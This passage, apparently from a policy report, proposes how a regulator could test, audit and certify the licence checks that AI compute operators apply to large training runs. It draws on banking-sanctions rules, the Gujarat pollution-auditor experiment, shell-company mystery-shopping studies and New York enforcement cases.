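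OFAC sets three requirements for testing and auditing a compliance program. First, testers and auditors must be independent of the work they examine, answer to senior management, and have enough skill, authority and resources. Second, their procedures must suit the program's sophistication and assess the firm's risks and controls objectively, whether employees or outsiders do the work. Third, when a test or audit confirms a weakness, the firm must act immediately and use compensating controls, as it must for any other weakness it discovers.

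A compute operator could adopt OFAC's rule on bad test results unchanged. If a test shows that the scheduling software accepts expired licences, staff should check licences by hand for the time being and recheck every large order since the last successful test, because a real customer may have placed one with an expired licence.

Independent testing is harder to arrange, because the engineers who understand the scheduling software well enough to test it are often the ones who built it. A large cloud provider could borrow engineers from another team and have them report to its internal auditor, but a small one would probably need outside testers. At an operator that trains its own models, the testers, like the compliance officer, should report to independent directors.

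The New York Department of Financial Services' Part 504 is more detailed about software. It requires banks to test a filter from end to end, before and after it goes live. The tests cover data matching, the matching logic, and the filter's settings, inputs and outputs. They also include model validation, which checks that the software's calculations work as its designers intended.

An operator would have to adapt these tests to its own calculations. Before launch, a tester could enter Northfield's order for 20,000 H100s for 90 days and confirm that the software calculates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of possible work. After launch, the tester could place the same order through the sales system, add a 30-day extension and check that the total rises to about 2.05 × 10^26. This second test is needed because the software may use the correct formula but never receive the extension. TradeStation, the broker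 that switched off a location check to install an update, could have found its mistake the same day by running one test after the update.

The department's proposal also called for periodic testing of monitoring systems. The final rule omits those words, though banks must still keep their scenarios under review. An operator should test its licence check periodically anyway, because the check may go unused for months.

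### Tests, audits and inspections

A tester gives the system an input whose correct response is known and checks whether the system responds that way. For example, if the tester enters an order with an expired licence and the chips stay locked, the system has passed that test.

An audit covers the whole program, including the people who run it. An auditor might find that the software correctly held 12 orders last year, but that a sales director released three of them by hand.

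In an inspection, a public authority uses its legal powers to examine the firm. It can demand records, question staff and impose penalties, and it doesn't have to accept the firm's own analysis. Recor notes in *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* that if a bank's money-laundering risk assessment is missing or inadequate, US examiners must complete one themselves.

Recor, a compliance specialist, recommends three ways to check a bank's controls: putting a new transaction through the system, watching staff at work, and looking through documents for signs that someone approved each step. Yet most audit steps in his sample programs begin with obtaining and reviewing a document. A document review is unlikely to reveal a release that nobody recorded, so an operator's auditor should rely more on new transactions and observation.

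### Planted names and planted orders

Banks often buy their filters from vendors that keep the matching method secret. Recor suggests that a bank can still test such a filter with made-up transactions, only some of which should match the sanctions list. The tester enters names exactly as they appear on the list, then other details such as country names and bank codes, and finally misspelt versions of the names.

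The innocent transactions are necessary because a filter that stopped every payment would catch every listed name. The misspelt ones expose a fault only if the tester thinks of a spelling that the filter misses. Planting "SIS DOO" would have exposed the fault in Apple's filter, and planting "Krimea" would have exposed the one in Amazon's.

A licensing regulator could test operators in a similar way. It would create test companies, enter their licences in the register and authorise testers to order chips in their names. The entries would have to look real to the operator. These are some possible tests, assuming 90-day orders and 40 per cent utilisation:

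| Test order | Licence in the register | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s | Expired last week | Refuse and tell the regulator |
| 40,000 H100s | Revoked after the customer signed the contract | Refuse and tell the regulator |
| 50,000 H100s, enough for about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Valid, but only up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Hold until the customer cuts the order or the regulator raises the limit |
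| 12,000 H100s for each of three companies with the same owner | None | Connect the orders and hold all three |
| 40,000 H100s | Valid and large enough | Approve |

Each test should end when the operator makes its decision. Otherwise, 40,000 chips could sit idle for a fictitious customer, costing the operator $2.9 million a day in lost rent if each rents for $3 an hour. One person at the operator, such as the head of internal audit, could hold a sealed list of the tests and step in if one continued past the decision.

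The law would need to authorise the tests explicitly, because a tester who presented false company documents might otherwise commit fraud. It should also treat a failed test as a reason to fix the checks rather than as a violation, at least the first time. An operator that expected a fine for every failure would have little reason to run difficult tests of its own.

The main difficulty is making test orders realistic. An order for 40,000 H100s for 90 days is worth about $260 million, and a sales team would look closely at an unknown company that placed one. Established developers could place some test orders under their own names. They might agree if the regulator paid their costs, since they would also suffer if a less careful competitor trained without a licence.

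Testers could check monitoring more cheaply by renting 64 chips, telling the operator that they only run finished models, and then training a small model for a day. At $3 per chip per hour, this would cost about $4,600. An operator would not normally watch such a small customer, so the head of internal audit would have to add the account to the monitored group without telling the analysts. Passing this test would not prove that the software could recognise training on 20,000 chips.

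### How many tests are enough

If an operator misses a proportion p of bad orders, its chance of catching all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. As with a record of 20 clean orders, a perfect score on 20 planted ones proves little. At 95 per cent confidence, the regulator can rule out only miss rates above about 14 per cent. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, it needs about 300 tests without a miss, which an operator with a 1 per cent miss rate would manage only about one time in 20:

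0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

| Tests with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 per cent |
| 60 | 5 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |

One miss in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The regulator would need about 470 tests in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

An operator can't get these numbers from real orders. At four large orders a year, it would need 75 years to receive 300, and most would come from honest customers with valid licences. Nobody would know for certain which of the others the operator should have stopped, whereas a tester who plants an order knows the right answer in advance.

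An operator could run 300 tests through a copy of its software overnight, but the tests would have to differ, because software that refuses one expired licence will normally refuse 300 identical ones. The tester should draw each order at random from a wide range of chips, dates, owners and licence faults. Even then, the 1 per cent limit would apply only to the kinds of order in that range. It would not cover a developer that invented a new way to split its run.

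It is harder to test staff many times, because salespeople would soon become suspicious if strangers kept asking for thousands of chips. Ten operators could each face 30 live tests over several years. If they missed none, the regulator could say that their average miss rate was probably below 1 per cent. For any one operator, it could rule out only rates above about 10 per cent. The regulator should publish separate results for software and staff, since a combined score could hide poor results for one behind good results for the other.

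### Do gatekeepers ask for identification?

Researchers have already used planted customers on a large scale to test corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, which in practice often depends on the provider collecting proof of identity.

In 2010 and 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to set up a company (*Global Shell Games*). They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers of this service in 182 countries, asking what it would cost and which identity documents they would need. Of the providers that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none.

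The researchers also varied the emails at random to see whether providers were more careful with risky customers. Some emails came from consultants from countries such as Norway, and others from consultants from countries with a reputation for corruption who said they worked in government procurement. Excluding a separate US sample, about 9 per cent of approaches from each group led to an offer that required no documents. The figure fell to about 5 per cent for customers whose profile suggested terrorist financing. Reminding providers of the international rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main problem.

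Many providers never replied, which could have been a way of refusing suspicious customers. Findley and colleagues checked this by sending those providers a harmless enquiry. Most ignored that too, which suggests that their silence was usually not a refusal. Providers in several countries that regulate them almost always asked for documents. This is encouraging for licensing regimes, although those countries may differ from the rest in other ways.

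*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the test in 2020 and 2021. Many countries had tightened their ownership rules in the meantime, but the share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the small increase may not reflect a real change. But the results give no sign that the new rules improved providers' behaviour.

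A regulator of training licences can't judge operators by their written rules and should send test customers to find out what operators actually do. The percentages don't carry over, because a shell company may cost a few hundred dollars, while Northfield's order for 20,000 chips would be worth about $130 million and pass through a sales team. Resellers of computing time are a closer match, because there are more of them and strangers approach them more often. A regulator could email several hundred of them as a test customer and randomly vary whether that customer is willing to say who will use the chips.

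### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Test customers show whether an operator's staff do their job, but a regulator also needs to know whether the auditors do theirs. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent the report to the factory and the state regulator.

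The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

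Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two regions and randomly chose about half for the new system. It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
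3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one.

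Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut their pollution. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for these factories, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

This is good evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires, pays and checks them. Sending the report to the regulator was not enough, because auditors had done that under the old system too. But the experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken over a longer period, for instance if the engineering colleges began to collude with the auditors.

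### Who should choose and pay the auditor

A licensing regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system. It would approve a list of audit firms, assign them to operators at random and pay each firm a fixed fee from a central fund. Operators would pay into the fund according to how many chips they run.

The back-checks would need adapting, because with only ten operators, repeating one audit in five would mean two repeats a year. The regulator could recheck a random fifth of the large orders in every audit, with a second team recalculating the FLOP from the original logs. This would be a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, where the engineers could take a fresh sample of smoke or water, because if an operator had falsified its logs, both teams would work from the same false data.

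Finding enough auditors would also be difficult. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but far fewer firms understand both AI clusters and compliance, and some of those may sell other services to the operators. The regulator should exclude any firm that earns significant income from an operator or a developer. If this left only two or three firms, random assignment would achieve little, and the regulator might do better to employ its own auditors.

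Operators could object that an unfamiliar auditor would spend months learning how their systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they must first learn a client's business. Three years would probably be a reasonable compromise for a compute operator. An auditor might still become lenient in the hope of keeping a good client, but leniency could not win it another term if the regulator chose the next auditor.

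Duflo and colleagues judge from recent US history that concentration in the audit market has not kept reporting reliable without oversight. They do agree that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, which partly supports a different objection, that a large audit firm would not risk its reputation for one client.

Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. It would not cover a GPU cloud that trains no models of its own. If a company both develops models and rents out chips, an auditor could examine it as a developer without looking at how its cloud business checks customers. A training licence law would therefore need its own audit requirement for operators.

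### What an auditor may see

An auditor of licence checks needs the operator's orders, the register's responses, the chip inventory, the allocation logs and a record of every manual override. Even without customers' code or data, these records could reveal which developer is planning a large run and when.

The operator could replace customers' names with codes and have the auditor work on its premises without taking copies away. The auditor would see names only for a random sample of orders, chosen by code, and for any other order that looked suspicious. Its report to the regulator could name only the customers involved in violations.

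The auditor, not the operator, must choose the sample. An operator that wanted to hide an unlicensed run would leave it off the list of orders, so the auditor should also sample chips. It could pick chips at random from the inventory, choose a date for each, and ask which order the chip was serving on that date.

This method works well because large runs are hard to hide among chips. Suppose a cloud has a million H100s and secretly uses 33,000 of them, or 3.3 per cent, for an unlicensed 90-day run. If the auditor picks 90 chips at random and checks them on a day during the run, the chance of missing all 33,000 is only about 5 per cent:

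0.967^90 ≈ 0.05

If the operator claims that the chips were running small experiments, the auditor could ask how many other chips had the same label that day. An answer of 33,000 would be suspicious. The method fails if the inventory is incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with purchase records and electricity bills.

If the auditor can't tell whether two periods of training were for the same model, it should pass the case to the regulator, which could inspect the developer's files and would be legally required to protect them.

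A data-center landlord has no allocation logs to sample. Its auditor could instead count the tenant's servers and check that the count and the power supply match the tenant's declaration. A test tenant could also request 28 megawatts for an unregistered cluster to see whether the landlord refuses. But such leases take months to negotiate, so a landlord might be tested only once in several years. The regulator would learn much more by auditing the tenant, which keeps the records of each run.

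## Yearly certification by a board or senior officer

Part 504 requires each bank's board or a senior officer to certify its screening systems every year, so that senior managers can't later dismiss a faulty filter as the IT department's problem. OFAC's framework has no equivalent, though the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal for cloud providers included a yearly certificate.

### What the signers certify

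Under section 504.4, each institution must send the New York Department of Financial Services a board resolution or a senior officer's compliance finding by 15 April. If the board adopts it, every director signs. Otherwise the signers are one or more senior people responsible for management, operations, compliance or risk. The rule supplies the wording in Attachment A, which has three parts:

1. The signers have reviewed the documents, reports, certifications and opinions they needed, whether from employees, vendors or others.
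2. They have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the bank has a monitoring and filtering program that complies with section 504.3.
3. To the best of their knowledge, the program does comply with all of that section.

The bank must keep the records behind the certificate for five years.

The phrase "to the best of their knowledge" applies only to the third part. An officer who believed the filter worked but never asked for its test results could truthfully sign the third part, but not the second. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse, much as it is under BIS's presumption of knowledge.

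The second part is also weak, because an honest signer can never be sure that "all steps necessary" is true. After any failure, it is easy to name another step that the officer could have taken. A compute operator's certificate should list the steps instead.

### From proposal to final rule

The department proposed a harsher certificate in December 2015 and softened it in June 2016.

| | Proposal | Final rule |
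|---|---|---|
| Signatory | The chief compliance officer or equivalent | The board, or one or more senior officers |
| Work behind the signature | Review the programs, or have someone review them | Review the necessary documents and take all steps necessary to confirm compliance |
| Criminal penalties | Possible for an "incorrect or false" certificate | No mention, but the department keeps its powers under other laws |
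| Changes to the software | No changes intended to reduce reports of suspicious activity or made for lack of staff | No ban, but the bank must document serious defects and their repair |
| Supporting records | No set period | Five years |

The worst part of the proposal was the word "incorrect", because a compliance officer could have faced prosecution for an honest mistake about a system that other people had bought, built and staffed. Under the final rule, other laws still apply to anyone who lies in a certificate. KPMG's *Roadmap to certification* (2017) warned that a knowingly false certificate could have further consequences, and that those who certify might be personally liable.

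A licensing regulator should follow the final rule on most of these points, but should keep the ban on weakening the software to make up for a lack of staff.

### When the bank knows about a defect

In October 2017 the department issued answers to frequently asked questions, which Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017) reproduces. Under these answers, an institution may certify only if it complies with Part 504 on the certificate's effective date. Documenting defects and repairs, as section 504.3(d) requires, does not allow a bank to certify while the repairs are under way. The institution need not attach any explanation to the certificate, but it must keep supporting records in case the department wants them.

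Suppose a bank discovers in March that its filter has been skipping payments from one branch, and the repair will take until June. It has to file by 15 April, but it can't do so truthfully, because Attachment A has no wording for a program that doesn't yet comply. The bank can either miss the deadline and explain why to the department, or sign a false certification and hope the department doesn't find out.

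The answers also leave some doubt about whether a bank must have complied all year. The certificate covers the previous calendar year, but the department tests compliance on one date. A bank whose filter failed in February and worked again by December might think it could certify. An unlicensed 90-day training run could begin and end during such a failure at a compute operator, so the operator's certificate should cover every day of the period.

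New York's cybersecurity rule, Part 500, deals with known defects better. Since an amendment in November 2023, a firm must either certify that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge in writing that it did not. A firm that acknowledges a failure must identify the sections it didn't meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that it has finished them. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign. The acknowledgement gives the firm a lawful way to report a failure but doesn't excuse it.

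It also makes the other certificates more informative. Suppose managers at two of ten operators know their licence checks are defective. If the law offers only one form and all ten sign it, the regulator learns nothing, and 20 per cent of the certificates are false. If one of the two admits the defect instead, only one of the remaining nine certificates (11 per cent) is false, and the regulator knows which operator to help first.

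### New York's enforcement record

The department criticised Industrial Bank of Korea for a false certificate before it had charged anyone with filing one. Levine's *NYDFS Issues Enforcement Action Against Industrial Bank of Korea* reports that the department found the bank out of compliance with Part 504 during its 2018 examination cycle, yet the bank certified full compliance that April. The bank had plans to fix the problems, but the department did not consider that sufficient. The New York branch's compliance officer had warned management at least twice that the branch needed more compliance staff and better technology. The department fined the bank $35 million in 2020 for other violations but did not charge it under Part 504.

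Two years later the department charged Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading company. Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto* describes this as the first public case the firm knows of in which the department cited a violation of Part 504. Robinhood Crypto averaged 106,000 transactions a day in 2019 but monitored them by hand. It generated an exception report on a customer only after $250,000 of trading in six months, and it filed two suspicious activity reports in the period under examination. It certified compliance for 2019 even though the head of anti-money laundering at an affiliate had acknowledged that Robinhood Crypto did not comply, and the department called the certificate "improper".

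In September 2023, the department charged Shinhan Bank America under section 504.4 itself. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with bank for compliance failures* reports that the department had examined the bank seven times in less than ten years. In 2020 the bank had agreed on action plans to improve its controls. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* explains that the department used the unfinished plans as evidence that the bank still had gaps when it certified compliance.

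| Firm and date | Penalty paid to New York | Charge under Part 504 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Bank of Korea, April 2020 | $35 million | None |
| Robinhood Crypto, August 2022 | $30 million | Inadequate monitoring and improper certificate |
| Shinhan Bank America, September 2023 | $10 million | Incorrect certificate |
| Block, April 2025 | $40 million | None |
| Paxos, August 2025 | $26.5 million | Inadequate monitoring |

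Each penalty covers several failings, so the table doesn't show how much of it was for a false certification. The department also didn't add a certification charge in every case where it might have. Part 504 covers licensed money transmitters such as Block, which runs the payment service Cash App. According to NYDFS's *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025), Block's backlog of unreviewed alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020, but the department charged Block under its other rules on money laundering and virtual currency. In January 2023 it charged Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, with poor monitoring under section 504.3, but the violations that Willkie (2023) lists don't include a false certification.

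In the two cases where the department charged a firm over a false certificate, the firm or its group already had evidence of the problem. The certificate therefore gave the department an additional charge but did not uncover the problem.

A demand for specific information may be easier to enforce than a general certificate, because it is much easier to show that a firm left out records than that an officer didn't believe a whole program complied. In July 2026 the department fined a Swedish bank $50 million. Orrick's *NYDFS fines foreign bank $50M for allegedly withholding information from investigators* (2026) says the bank allegedly failed to produce information that the department had demanded in special reports.

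### Evidence from company accounts

The United States has a longer record with certificates for company accounts. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state, among other things, that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An officer who wilfully signs a false certificate can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

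Shortly before the Act passed, the US securities regulator ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the market did not react significantly to whether companies certified. Investors could apparently already tell which accounts to distrust. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied only banking groups and found share price gains after executives certified, particularly at those that were hard for outsiders to assess. A compute operator's internal records are also hard for outsiders to assess. But both studies measured what investors learned from certification, not whether it made executives more honest.

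Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting estimates, but more through business decisions such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also created a new audit regulator and required companies to assess their controls, so the study can't isolate the effect of officer certification. It does suggest a similar risk for training licence checks, because sales staff and customers may prefer several small reservations if officers certify only large ones.

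Prosecutors have also found false certification difficult to prove. They first used the new offence against Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth. Several of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

The evidence for certification is much weaker than the Gujarat experiment's evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid. A regulator that could get only one of these reforms should choose independent auditors. But a certificate costs little to add, and it can help auditors by committing managers to factual statements that others can check.

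### Three objections

Compliance officers may fear being blamed for other people's decisions. The officer at Industrial Bank of Korea's New York branch asked for resources and didn't get them, and under the 2015 proposal the bank's compliance chief would have had to sign the certification alone. Thomson Reuters quotes a specialist who describes an "illusion of authority" among officers with the title but not the power to obtain staff or better systems. At Robinhood Crypto, the chief compliance officer reported to the director of product operations. The best protection is to make the chief executive, who controls the budget, sign too. The compliance officer should also be able to send the regulator a separate statement without anyone's permission.

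Good candidates may also refuse the job. Jenner & Block note that federal rules forbid US banks to buy insurance that covers their directors and officers for certain civil penalties, so a signer could have to pay a fine personally. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2009) found that directors' pay and insurance premiums rose after the Act, with a heavier burden on small companies. Large compute operators can afford these costs more easily than small GPU clouds. The law could reduce the problem by punishing signers only for statements they made recklessly or knew were false. The company would still be strictly liable for a missed licence check, even if its officers had signed in good faith.

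The most persuasive objection is that signing becomes routine. Executives sign many documents, and an assistant can copy last year's certificate in a minute. The case of Paxos, which issued a digital dollar token with Binance, shows that a confident statement may be poor evidence of compliance. According to NYDFS's *In the Matter of Paxos Trust Company, LLC*, Paxos asked Binance in 2019 whether it was keeping US customers off its exchange, and Binance's compliance chief said it was. Paxos did not test the claim, but helped draft a letter repeating it, which Binance signed and sent to NYDFS. After a press report in October 2020, Paxos found 99 of its US clients sending tokens directly to Binance, and two Paxos employees managed to trade from New York.

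An operator's certificate should contain numbers that change each year and that the regulator can compare with its own records. For example, the licence register would show how many queries the operator made. If the operator certified that it had checked four orders but the register had received only three queries, the regulator could ask how the operator had checked the fourth.

### A draft certificate for a compute operator

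The example below covers January to March for an invented GPU cloud. It assumes the rules suggested earlier, under which the operator checks any reservation that could provide more than 10^26 FLOP and reports any reservation above 700,000 H100-hours to the regulator.

1. **Coverage.** This certificate covers all 210,000 AI chips that the company owns, leases or controls at its six sites.
2. **Large reservations.** The company received two reservations that could perform more than 10^26 FLOP. It checked both before releasing any chips. One customer had a valid licence, and the other declared in writing that its run would stay below the threshold.
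3. **Reports.** The company reported all 31 reservations above 700,000 H100-hours to the regulator before releasing the chips.
4. **Running totals.** The company compared customers' compute use with their declarations and licence limits every day except 9 and 10 February, when the software failed. It checked those two days on 11 February and found no violation.
5. **Manual releases.** Staff bypassed the automatic lock once. Annex A gives the order, the reason and the two employees who approved it.
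6. **Tests.** Independent testers put 300 varied orders through a copy of the software, which responded correctly to 299. The company repaired the fault on 3 March and rechecked every large order since the last successful test.
7. **Enquiries.** The signers read the test report and questioned the heads of sales and engineering, who certified that the records of contracts, extensions and chips were complete.
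8. **Suspected violations.** The signers have told the regulator about every unlicensed run that they know of or have good reason to suspect. They do not certify that no other unlicensed run took place.

Officers can truthfully sign the first seven statements if the company keeps proper records, but they couldn't truthfully promise that no customer trained a model without a licence. A developer could split one run among several cloud providers without any of them knowing, or resume an old run from a saved checkpoint and call it a new one.

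Adding "to the best of my knowledge" to such a promise would make it easier to sign but nearly useless, because officers could sign more comfortably the fewer questions they had asked. An unqualified promise would push operators to inspect customers' code or turn large customers away. The eighth statement covers only what the signers know or have reason to suspect, and the seventh makes it harder for them to avoid finding out.

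The manual release, the failed test and the two missing days do not make this certificate false, but knowingly leaving them out would have. Admitting a defect should reduce any penalty for it, as voluntary disclosure does under OFAC's guidelines. Otherwise officers would have a strong reason to hide a failed test and report all 300 as correct.

A data-center landlord could not sign most of these statements, because it has no compute reservations or compute totals to report. It could certify how many megawatts it supplied to each tenant and that it confirmed each AI cluster's registration before switching on the power. The tenant would have to certify the rest.

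### Who should sign, and how often

The chief executive and the compliance officer should both sign. The compliance officer is more likely to know about a manual release, and the chief executive has the power to prevent the next one. Part 504 lets a single senior officer sign for a bank, which is too weak for an operator whose compliance officer may depend on the chief executive for their job. Two signatures don't guarantee compliance, since Binance's chief executive and compliance officer both knew about the forbidden customers. At an operator that trains its own models, an independent director should also sign for the company's internal runs, after hearing from the outside auditor without executives in the room.

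A yearly certificate would come too late to affect most runs. A 90-day run that begins on 1 March ends in late May, but the operator's certificate for that year would arrive more than ten months later, on 15 April. The developer might have released the model by then.

If certificates were quarterly and due two weeks after each quarter, the first would arrive on day 45 of the run, when the regulator could still stop it. But a run that began on 1 April would finish on 29 June, before the next certificate was due. The operator therefore also needs a short statement for each large reservation. Before the chips are released, the compliance officer would certify the result of the register query, the calculation of the run's size and the customer's declaration, if there is one. The officer would sign again if the customer extended the reservation, and again at the end of the run to confirm the total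 compute used.

An operator with four large orders a year might need only about a dozen such statements, plus four quarterly certificates. The chief executive would not have to sign the individual statements, so a customer would not have to wait if the chief executive were travelling.

### One operator in several countries

Suppose the GPU cloud has sites in the United States, Germany and Japan, and sends the same certificate to all three governments. If a software fault makes one number wrong, the company has made the same false statement three times. In the United States, someone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can be imprisoned for up to five years. Another country might punish carelessness, or have no penalty for individuals. The company would be tempted to have a manager in the country with the mildest law sign the certificate.

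Authorities sometimes coordinate such cases within one country. Jenner & Block report that Shinhan Bank America settled with New York and two federal agencies on the same day, for a combined $25 million. Industrial Bank of Korea also resolved its New York case alongside federal prosecutors, who took a further $51 million. Coordinating across borders would be harder, especially if one government wanted to protect the operator.

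The licensing agreement could split the certificate into a local part and a group part. A manager in each country would certify the chips, overrides and tests at the local sites. The group's chief executive and compliance officer would certify the totals for customers that use several sites, and send that part to one lead regulator, which would share it with the others. Without the group part, managers in three countries could each sign truthfully even though one customer's combined total exceeded the threshold.

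The participating governments would also have to agree that signers are personally liable only for knowing or reckless falsehoods, and that nobody is punished twice for the same statement. If an operator admits a defect in one country's certificate, every participating country should treat the admission as a voluntary disclosure.
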